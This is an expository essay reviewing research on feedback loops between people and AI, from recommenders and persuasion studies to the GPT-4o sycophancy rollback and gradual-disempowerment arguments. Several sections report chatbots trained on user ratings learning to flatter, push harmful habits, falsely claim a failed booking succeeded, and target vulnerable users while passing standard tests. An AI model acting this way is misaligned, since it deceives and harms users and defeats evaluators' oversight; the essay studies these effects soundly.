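Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, consider any software agent whose reward depends on what its user does, from news recommenders to fitness trackers. They distinguish four kinds of interaction: deception, coercion, trading and nudging. In the ordinary sense of those words, a hotel website deceives if it falsely says that other customers want the same room, and coerces if it threatens to cancel an existing booking unless the guest buys breakfast. It trades if it offers a discount for booking today, and nudges if it lists the most profitable room first.

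Each of these can work without changing the user's tastes. Burr and colleagues treat addiction and changes in belief separately, as second-order effects. A system that plans ahead could use any of the four to produce such effects, for example by offering a free month of a game to get the user into the habit of playing it.

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment that tested how well a trained program could steer people's immediate choices. People chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen, and after each choice a smiley or a sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would give a reward, with the goal of making people prefer one particular square. It could not reward that square more often, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each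 square.

The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played a version with no adversary. They then used reinforcement learning to train the steering program against this imitation. When 157 new people played against the program, they chose the target square 70 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards. The program did slightly better against the imitation, at 76.4 percent.

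In simulations, the program put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them. If someone has an 80 percent chance of choosing the left square, they will miss a reward on the right four times out of five. Both squares held rewards equally often, but the players didn't see that they did.

Planning mattered here because each reward affected many later choices, and the program could give only a limited number. Chasnov's third program had steered people without planning ahead. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained their program on an artificial learner, which it steered to the target 73.4 percent of the time. An earlier study had achieved a similar result, but its method required knowing the learner's learning rule. The newer program inferred this rule from examples, which is a large practical advantage because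 nobody knows the rules by which people learn.

The 70 percent figure is evidence of influence over choices during a short game, but it doesn't show that anyone developed a lasting preference for the left-hand square. The researchers also used the same method for a different goal, training one version of the program to produce a fair outcome in a game about social exchange.

### Chatbots trained on approval

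Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have far more ways to influence someone than two squares do. After learning to predict text, they usually get further training on feedback about their answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when that feedback is users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a second language model to play the users, and repeatedly trained the chatbot on the ratings these simulated users gave its answers.

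The starting model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few cycles it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. In another setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

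In a setting that resembled therapy, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users likely to reward harmful answers. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions in the conversation, and gave them harmful answers while answering almost everyone else appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A test that averages over ordinary users would probably miss a problem confined to 2 percent of users.

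Williams and colleagues found that mixing in safety training data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the failure and began to talk people out of booking.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real people plausibly also give high ratings to bad behaviour. They also cite a study with real evaluators by Wen and colleagues, in which similar training made models better at misleading people about whether an answer was correct.

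The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so most of this manipulation required hardly any planning. In the therapy setting, the user gave one rating and never came back, so the model could not gain from any later change in them. It had learned to please the user as they were, even though its answer might have harmed a real person.

To tell pleasing a user from planning to change them, we can imagine replacing the user after every round with a fresh copy who remembers nothing. A strategy that stops working when the user is replaced was benefiting from a change in them. Flattery would still get a thumbs-up. The chess video would stop working because the new viewer has no taste for chess, so even a system that plans ahead should go back to comedy.

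One of the settings comes closer to planning. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decided, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly if they had enjoyed the activity. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. In this setting, the model gained from what its advice led people to do, although the researchers call the set-up unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, expecting longer horizons to make manipulation worse, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

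### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

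OpenAI trained the model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making higher-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

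OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

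OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This fits a system that had learned to please people one answer at a time. Neither account describes a model that accepted a lower rating now in order to change someone and earn a higher one later. Both are OpenAI's reports on its own mistake, so they are better evidence of what it changed than of how much each change mattered.

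OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that people enjoy once and soon find tiresome, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. But a system trained to maximise satisfaction over months could also gain by making people easier to satisfy, so correcting short-sightedness can create the same incentive as in the chess example.

Only OpenAI could correct this loop, and it reversed the update within days. A gradual change in what users want would be harder to notice, because satisfied users would keep giving good ratings.

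### How common is this in practice?

De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as promising but "largely experimental", and say that companies have not yet deployed it widely. This is strong evidence against assuming that any feed that changes someone's tastes must be planning to do so. However, the 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues credits work at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere with significant improvements in real use. Both can be right if a few large companies have used the method successfully while most systems still rank by immediate predictions. Neither paper shows that a working recommender has raised its score by changing what people like, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

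Long-term effects are also hard to learn from data. In the chess example the benefit arrives in the next round, but a real change in taste may take months and have many causes. Suppose a company wants to test whether a new ranking raises the share of users who are still active after six months from 50 to 50.5 percent. It would need about 160,000 people in each group, by a standard rule of thumb. A large platform has enough users to test a few rankings this way, but not every possible sequence of posts.

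Whether reinforcement learning gives a system an incentive to plan changes in its users depends on which later rewards the training counts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-4o, for example, but by its own account it scored responses to a prompt rather than changes in a person over many months.

Sellers have long taken later rewards into account. A coffee company might give away a bag that costs it $5, knowing that one person in ten will acquire a taste for the coffee and bring in $96 of profit over the next year. Each free bag then returns $9.60 on average. As in the chess example, the company accepts an early loss for a later gain. A confidence trickster plans in the same way when he repays a small loan on time so that the victim will trust him with a large one.

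A casino that gives a customer a free hotel room is likewise investing in her later gambling. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* describes how businesses exploit predictable errors of judgement for profit. That is a different skill, because a misleading discount can work on someone the seller will never meet again.

Planning to change a customer therefore doesn't require AI. A trained planner could make a separate plan for each person and find strategies that no marketer had thought of. It could also leave less evidence of its aim. A regulator who suspected the coffee company could look for the aim in its marketing plan, but the designers of a feed might have written down only a request for clicks and a value of *g*. To find out whether the feed was choosing posts to change its users for later gain, an investigator could run it beside a copy with *g* set to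 0 and look for posts that the planner chose even though it predicted fewer clicks from them that day.

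## People and chatbots learning from each other

Researchers can compare two versions of a feed because both choose from the same set of posts. A chatbot has no such set because it writes a new reply each time. It can discuss almost any subject, give reasons, and answer an objection someone has just raised. People also reply in sentences, which reveal far more than clicks, and the company can use what they write to train its next model.

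Conversations between people and chatbots can form feedback loops on three time scales. Within a conversation, everything the user types becomes part of the model's input for its next reply, although the model's parameters stay the same. Over weeks or months, a chatbot with a memory feature can draw on a user's earlier conversations. Across generations of models, text from people who used one model can become training data for another. Each time scale needs its own evidence, because a conversation can change someone's mind without changing any model, or the reverse.

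### Persuasion in a single conversation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how far a chatbot and a skilled person can move someone's opinion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

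The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant.

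The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

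The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants who had talked to it gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than the control group did, while those who had talked to the fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation may therefore have little lasting effect, but people who consult a chatbot daily have many conversations.

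The AI could adapt its arguments to each person's replies, but the researchers did not retrain it on the results. The experiment therefore shows a feedback loop within a conversation, but beyond the conversation it shows only the AI's effect on the person.

### Advice that agrees with the user

Hackenburg's persuaders argued for a position that someone else had chosen, whereas a sycophantic chatbot endorses the user's own. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, did this. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 percent of cases on average.

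In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. After eight rounds, those whose behaviour the chatbot had endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

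Another experiment suggests that this effect doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine. The researchers showed 801 people a reply about an imagined conflict, labelled as written by either a person or an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how the reply affected their judgement. A flattering friend might have much the same effect, though friends are available less often than chatbots.

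The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves rather than flattery making them surer. The evidence of reliance is also indirect, because Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did.

They warn that training on users' satisfaction could make chatbots still more agreeable. Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, and the GPT-4o update, provide evidence for this half of the loop. Cheng and colleagues provide evidence for the other half, in which agreeable answers change people and earn higher ratings. Neither set of experiments followed the same people and the same model through the whole loop.

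### When the chatbot remembers

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in March that her sister is selfish, and the chatbot stores the remark. In June she asks about a family quarrel. The chatbot uses the remark to interpret the quarrel, she finds the answer convincing, and the chatbot stores the new conversation too. A complaint made on one bad day could then influence its advice for months.

Some evidence suggests that stored history changes a chatbot's behaviour. Jain and colleagues (2025) gave language models two weeks of conversations from 38 people and found that the models tended to agree with users more with this context. But this finding covers only the user's influence on the chatbot.

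Dohnány and colleagues propose that, over extended conversations, a chatbot's tendencies and a person's own biases can reinforce each other, which can strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable users and leave them more isolated. They offer this framework to explain reported cases and don't measure how often such cases occur.

*Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that users tended to continue conversations in which chatbots endorsed their delusions. The endorsement may have kept them talking, or people absorbed in a delusion may both write more and be more likely to prompt the chatbot to endorse it. Randomly turning off the memory feature for some ordinary users would better test whether stored history contributes to changes in belief.

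### A small bias that grew

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, reproduced part of the loop across generations in an experiment that used a picture-classifying neural network rather than a chatbot.

Fifty people each looked at 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It then answered "sad" for 65 percent of a new set of pictures, half of which were sad.

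The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. If the answers had nothing to do with the faces, but 53 percent of them were "sad", the best way to predict them would be to answer "sad" every time. When the researchers trained a network on random answers with this slight tilt, it did answer "sad" every time. With accurate answers and the same tilt, the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. The participants' real answers, which were right 63 percent of the time, produced a result in between.

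Another 50 people then judged faces before and while interacting with the network. On each trial with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time before the interaction. During it, their first answers were "sad" 56.3 percent of the time, rising to 61.4 percent in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's response to the same picture, so they had learned its bias and weren't simply copying.

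For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people. Fifty participants studied the original group's answers and then judged ten new pictures each. They answered "sad" 54.8 percent of the time, a rate not significantly different from the original group's. When another 50 people saw these participants' answers, their own judgements hardly changed.

In two more versions, the researchers misled participants about whether the answers came from AI or another person. The table gives the average percentage-point rise in "sad" answers compared with each group's earlier judgements.

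| Source of the answers | Participants thought it was AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Both the network's answers and the AI label therefore made a difference. Even human answers increased people's bias when people believed a machine had produced them. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, the label didn't affect people's judgement. People may think machines are better than humans at averaging faces, but have less reason to think they are better at judging family quarrels.

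The comparison favours the network because its bias was about 15 points, while the human answers had a bias of about 5 and were less consistent, since they came from 50 different people. A single adviser with a strong, steady bias might have passed it on just as well. The experiment shows that an ordinary training method amplified a bias that people passed on almost unchanged, but it doesn't rule out people learning a strong bias from one another.

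Glickman and Sharot also showed that people can learn a bias from a program that doesn't use machine learning. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and showed them answers from programs with fixed rules. A program that overestimated by 25 points on average raised people's estimates by about 2 points. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two effects were about the same size.

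Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When the researchers used it to generate pictures of financial managers, 85 percent showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent before. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

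The researchers ran the loop only once in each experiment. They didn't retrain the network on the answers of people it had influenced, so they couldn't see whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted after the experiments ended.

### Words that spread after ChatGPT

If people learn from a model's habits, some of those habits should appear in their speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) searched transcripts of academic talks on YouTube for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. Some of these words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A later version of the study added podcasts, where people are less likely to read from a script.

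The timing is suggestive, but ChatGPT became available almost everywhere at once, so the researchers had no comparable group of speakers who never encountered it and had to estimate how common the words would have been without it. Some speakers may also have read out text that ChatGPT wrote, so that the words reached the audience without becoming part of the speaker's own vocabulary. Words also become more or less popular for other reasons.

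Stronger evidence would come from giving some people a chatbot that never uses "delve" and recording how they speak a year later. Even that test could miss part of the effect, because someone using the altered chatbot might still pick up "delve" from a colleague. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that habits people form with chatbots can spread from person to person.

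The study is evidence that models influence how people speak. Those changes in speech could plausibly affect later models, since companies can train models on transcripts of talks, but the study doesn't show that this has happened.

### Models that learn from other models' text

Part of the loop can also bypass people, when one model's text becomes training data for the next. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

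Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and each new model learns how common words are from 1,000 words that the last model produced. The word has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a given sample. If it doesn't appear, a model trained only on that sample can never produce it again. Adding human writing can reintroduce the word, and other researchers have found that keeping the original data can prevent collapse.

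In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) gives a more general reason why retraining need not go wrong. He assumes that part of what a model predicts, such as the quality of a video, doesn't depend on the model, and he calls this part the stable signal. If training also penalises large predictions, retraining can settle on predictions proportional to the stable signal, even when the model strongly influences its own data.

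In the library whose forecasts grew without limit, ten people came regardless and each person forecast brought another 1.2. Suppose the librarian now divides each new forecast by 1.5:

new forecast = (10 + 1.2 × old forecast) / 1.5

Starting from 0, the forecasts rise to 6.7, 12 and 16.3, and eventually settle at 33.3. If 20 people would attend another kind of event regardless, its forecast settles at 66.7. Whatever numbers the librarian starts with, the second forecast settles at twice the first, the same ratio as the original interest.

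The forecasts are no longer accurate, since the librarian forecasts 33.3 people and 50 come. Hardt shows that one can calculate the ordinary stable forecast from successive rounds of retraining, but for this library that forecast is still −50, which is impossible.

Retraining can also rank things in the wrong order if the model influences some more than others. Suppose each person forecast for the second event brings only another 0.5 people. Its forecast then settles at 20, below the first event's 33.3, although twice as many people originally wanted it. Something similar could happen with beliefs if people rely on a chatbot for medical questions but have firm opinions about football.

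Hardt extends the argument to language models that train on a mixture of human and generated text. In the simplest case, if a tenth of each generation's training text is new human writing, the gap between the model's word frequencies and people's shrinks by a tenth each time. This assumes the model hasn't influenced the human writing. If people have adopted half of the model's excess use of "delve", the gap between the model's usage and their original usage shrinks by only a twentieth.

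A model could recover the stable signal perfectly and still be wrong. Prejudices that people held before the first chatbot are also independent of the model, so retraining could preserve them.

### Could beliefs or skills become locked in?

Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that the loop between people and language models could entrench beliefs much as earlier loops entrenched technologies. Models learn beliefs from people's text and repeat them to users, who then hold them more confidently and write more text expressing them. Over many rounds, opinions become less diverse, and false beliefs may become hard to correct.

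They found this pattern in simulations of the full loop. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the diversity of concepts also fell after the release of some new versions. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a new version may attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks. A narrower range of conversations also doesn't show that people's beliefs have narrowed, or that later models learned from the change.

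People could also become locked in by losing skills. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, model a population in which each person works either alone or with AI. Working alone gradually raises a person's skill toward 1, and using AI lets it fall, in the simplest case toward 0. With one set of values from the paper, the payoffs are

- working alone: the person's skill
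- using AI: 0.6 − 0.25*x*

where *x* is the share of people using AI. The AI payoff falls as more people use it because their work becomes more alike.

If nobody uses AI, everyone has a skill of 1, and switching to AI would reduce a person's payoff to 0.6. If everybody uses AI, skills have fallen to 0, and a person who stopped using it would get 0 instead of 0.35. Both situations therefore sustain themselves. If people occasionally switch at random, the AI's basic value has to rise from 0.6 to about 0.93 before the population moves to AI, and then fall to about 0.33 before people move back.

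This version assumes everyone has average skill. When Frigerio and colleagues model individuals separately, those who keep working alone stay skilled. This weakens the lock-in but can split the population into experts and people who depend on AI. The model contains no new data about real workers. Its AI also never learns from anyone, so similar equations could describe drivers who lose their sense of direction by relying on satellite navigation.

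### The full loop in Go

People and programs have repeatedly adapted to each other in the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from human games, then improved by playing itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Frisch, Kay and Tomei (2025), in *Synthetic Counteradaptation*, highlight its 37th move in the second game, which astonished experts who later saw it as an innovation. The paper describes Lee's unexpected 78th move in the game he won as an adaptation to AlphaGo's style, although one brilliant move is weak evidence of that.

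There is better evidence that professional Go players changed how they play. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs surpassed human players, professionals made better moves and tried more new ones. They had begun to study with these programs, which makes AI a likely cause, but Shin and colleagues could not compare them with similar professionals who had no access to the programs.

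People later learned to exploit strong programs. Researchers, including some at the safety organisation FAR AI, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of AlphaGo's successors. Its attacks showed that KataGo could miss threats to a large ring of its own stones. The attacking program was poor at ordinary Go, but people could learn its method. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

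KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. The updated versions defended better against the known attack, but researchers trained new attackers that could still beat them. Human games had shaped a program, programs had changed how people played, and a weakness people could exploit had changed how a program was trained.

This loop involved several programs and different groups of people, and its designers decided when to retrain. A lost game also gave a clear sign that something had gone wrong, which most conversations with chatbots don't. If a chatbot teaches its users a false belief and they repeat it in text that trains the next model, the mistake may not be apparent from the text.

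## Whether AI differs in degree or in kind

Professional Go players learned from one another for centuries before they learned from programs. AI became part of an existing feedback loop, and may have turned it into a different kind of loop or only made it stronger. The loop would be different in kind if it had a component that no loop without AI has, or if it behaved in a way that strengthening the old components could not produce.

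One way to test whether AI differs in degree or in kind is to ask whether the slot-machine designers' office could do the same with unlimited staff and no delay. The comparison is fairer if the staff can use their own judgement, keep records and build simple mechanisms, but cannot work through a trained model's arithmetic. Without that last limit, enough clerks could work out a language model's replies with pencils, because the arithmetic is simple, but they would be running an AI program by hand. With the limit, the office could still do a great deal, such as giving every gambler a personal adviser who wrote to them daily, and the only thing it could not achieve by hiring people is operating without them.

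### The case for a difference in degree

In *The Control Revolution* (1986), the sociologist James Beniger traced modern information technology back to the railways. Steam moved goods and people faster than companies could keep track of them. After two passenger trains collided head-on in Massachusetts in 1841, the Western Railroad gave its managers clearly defined duties and required regular reports. Manufacturers later had a similar problem when factories could make more than people were ready to buy. They advertised to raise demand and used market research to find out whether the advertising had worked. In the 1930s the Nielsen company began using a device that recorded which radio stations a household listened to.

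On this view, AI continues a long series of tools for gathering information about people, processing it and acting on it. Beniger defined control as "purposive influence toward a predetermined goal". This is looser than the strict sense because it includes advertisers who influence people for a purpose without keeping sales near any particular value. His argument depends on grouping technologies by the job they do, but two tools can do the same job with different effects. Nielsen's device, for example, could not change the programme for one household while the family was listening. Beniger's history also suggests that a difference in degree can matter a lot. A train was only a faster way to travel, but its speed forced railways to invent a new form of management.

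In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, although nobody knows all of it, and a language model similarly sums up an enormous amount of text. They think it is a mistake to treat a language model as an intelligent agent.

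If this argument is right, loops with language models should resemble older ones, such as the loop between option traders and the formula that changed their prices. It assumes that a model mostly summarises what people have written. That assumption is less convincing for systems that also learn by trial and error, and for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A defender could reply that bureaucracies also act, by collecting taxes and refusing permits. But bureaucracies act through officials, who can object to an order.

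The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform society as electricity did, but they expect this to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* points out that factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised buildings and work around them. They expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think people can keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access.

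Slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct a harmful loop, but this probably applies more to hospitals than to chatbots. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it can rely on a new system, whereas OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering went straight to people who already used ChatGPT. But OpenAI noticed the problem through ordinary monitoring and withdrew the update within days, so the episode gives some support both to the view that AI differs in kind and to the view that it differs only in degree.

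### The case for a difference in kind

A canteen that puts salad in front of the lasagne is using a *nudge*, an arrangement that makes people more likely to choose one option but leaves them free to choose another. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that data-driven software had produced a much more powerful version, which she named the *hypernudge*. Unlike the canteen's arrangement, which is the same for everyone all day, a hypernudge changes for each person as new data arrive. When a driver ignores a navigation app's route, the app suggests another and the company gets a record of the detour, which can affect the routes that other drivers see.

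A hypernudge updates continuously, while the salad counter stays the same unless someone counts the plates and rearranges it. This is a real difference, but it isn't unique to software, since a waiter also changes his suggestions when a customer hesitates. Yeung's argument also depends on constant updating making a nudge much stronger. Experiments on real feeds give this limited support, since most found effects that were small or hard to detect. Her concern that people can't see how software is steering them is harder to answer. Anyone can walk into the canteen and see where the salad is, but other people can't see the routes on a driver's phone, so a hypernudge is harder to correct whether or not it is stronger.

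In *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023), Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues claim that the feedback loop between people and AI takes "unprecedented" forms. They use *coevolution* for a process in which people and learning programs continuously influence each other, and they want a new field of research to study it. They acknowledge that people also coevolved with the press, radio and television, and that librarians, friends and advertisers have always influenced choices. But they argue that AI has "magnified" how widespread and persuasive recommendations are, how much of a record they leave, and how fast and complex the loop is.

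"Magnified" describes a difference in degree. The best candidate for a difference in kind is perhaps the record that platforms keep, because a platform can store every recommendation beside the choice that followed, while a librarian remembers only some of them. But casinos' loyalty cards already recorded each bet. Pedreschi and colleagues also point out that companies can retrain AI with little or no human oversight, which changes who does the updating. They admit, however, that outside researchers don't know how often platforms retrain. Existing studies also don't follow the same users through a recommendation, their reaction and the retraining that results. Independent researchers have therefore hardly measured the loop that is claimed to be new.

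The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more specific danger in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A program that maximises clicks can score well by learning what people like, but also by changing people so that they are easier to predict. Suppose one user clicks on half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing posts, while another clicks on 90 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other. If both see an even mixture, both click half the time. A feed that knows their tastes can get clicks on 90 percent of posts from the second user by showing only the preferred kind, but it gets only 50 percent from the first whatever mixture it shows, so it would gain by turning the first user into the second.

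Russell's argument requires that posts can change people in this way, that training rewards the later clicks, and that the program finds the strategy. Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommenders found such strategies when the first two conditions held, but nobody has shown that a working feed does this. Russell also suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, which may not be true of every platform. Companies wanted predictable customers long before AI. A cereal maker gains when a shopper stops comparing brands, and it advertises for years to produce that habit.

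Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do nearly all of this more cheaply, people could lose their influence over institutions that kept running, even if no AI seized power. Losing influence in one area could also make losing it in another more likely. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to change the law.

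Earlier machines replaced people in some jobs but left them necessary in others, so replacement in nearly every role would be new. Some governments have already come to need their people less, though. A government with large oil revenues depends less on its taxpayers, and some such governments treat their citizens badly. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, so laws and habits can protect people when a government needs their money less. But Norway still needed workers and soldiers. AI may therefore differ in kind, depending on a forecast of how much human work it will be able to replace.

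### Seven proposed differences

For each difference, the table gives the closest system without AI.

| Proposed difference | Closest system without AI | Does the difference survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A steam-engine governor | No. AI is faster than people, but simple mechanisms can also respond at once. |
| Scale | Broadcast television | No. Television reached as many people with one message. |
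| Personal tailoring | A private tutor | In degree. A tutor can tailor more closely, but only for a few pupils. |
| A learned model of the user | A shopkeeper who knows the regulars | In degree. Software can copy what it has learned to millions of devices. |
| Planning | A seller who gives away coffee to create a taste for it | In degree. A program can make a separate plan for each customer. |
| Open-ended language | A human adviser | In degree. A chatbot is cheaper and always available. |
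| Updating without human designers | The X-15's self-adjusting controls | Partly. The controls changed their gain but could not redesign themselves. |

Nearly every row of the table compares AI with a different system. For example, a governor is fast but can't hold a conversation, and a tutor can't talk with a million pupils at once. No system without AI combines all seven properties, but the unlimited office could combine the first six if every user had a tutor and the tutors shared their notes. No real office could afford this, so the combination is new in practice, but it is still a difference in degree.

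The last row is different because an office can't remove its need for staff by adding more of them. People who run a loop can refuse an instruction, warn a newspaper or notice something that nobody asked them to measure. They can also go along with a harmful plan, so their presence doesn't guarantee safety. Mechanisms like the X-15's controls worked without people, but only within a fixed design. A system that could revise its own design in unforeseen ways, with nobody involved, would have a property that both the office and the mechanism lack.

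A technology that changes without a designer would be new, but bacteria already change this way when they become resistant to antibiotics.

### When more of the same changes the outcome

A loop can also change its behaviour without gaining a new part. The library's forecasts, for example, grew without limit when the audience responded more strongly. Similarly, an epidemic dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average and spreads if each infects more than one. The virus can pass this threshold without gaining a new ability.

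Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation with another threshold. Once the share of drivers using navigation services passed a certain level, the services could increase both travel time and emissions. The advice may suit each driver, but too many drivers end up on the same roads. The app's program can stay the same when use crosses the threshold.

Applying this argument to AI in general requires showing that AI strengthens a particular loop and that the loop was already close to its critical value. It is often plausible that AI strengthens a loop, since a better prediction may draw a stronger response, but researchers have rarely measured how close the loop was to its critical value. Speeding up a loop isn't enough on its own. If each change returns at 90 percent of its size, doubling the number of turns per day makes a simple loop of this kind settle sooner.

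A feedback loop's speed matters more when the people correcting it are slower than the loop. If a harm grows by 1 percent a day, a regulator who checks monthly will find it about 35 percent larger than at the last check, while one who checks yearly will find it nearly 38 times as large. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that companies can change AI systems in days, while skills, laws and customs take weeks to years to adapt. A society that passes a tipping point in the meantime may find it difficult or impossible to go back.

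In the same paper, Trivedi and colleagues also argue that the harder a system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster people and other programs change those patterns. This adaptation might keep a loop from running away, but the result can still be bad. In the paper's hypothetical example, competing AI booking systems reserve restaurant tables their users may not want, which leads restaurants to overbook. Reserving extra tables then stops working, but restaurants may be left empty and diners without a table.

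Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, derive thresholds from a model in which AI depends on people. AI systems in the model belong to families that share technology, so one fault can damage many systems at once, and people help to restore them. Helping people slows a family's growth, but it can benefit the family in the long run if people preferentially restore the systems that helped them.

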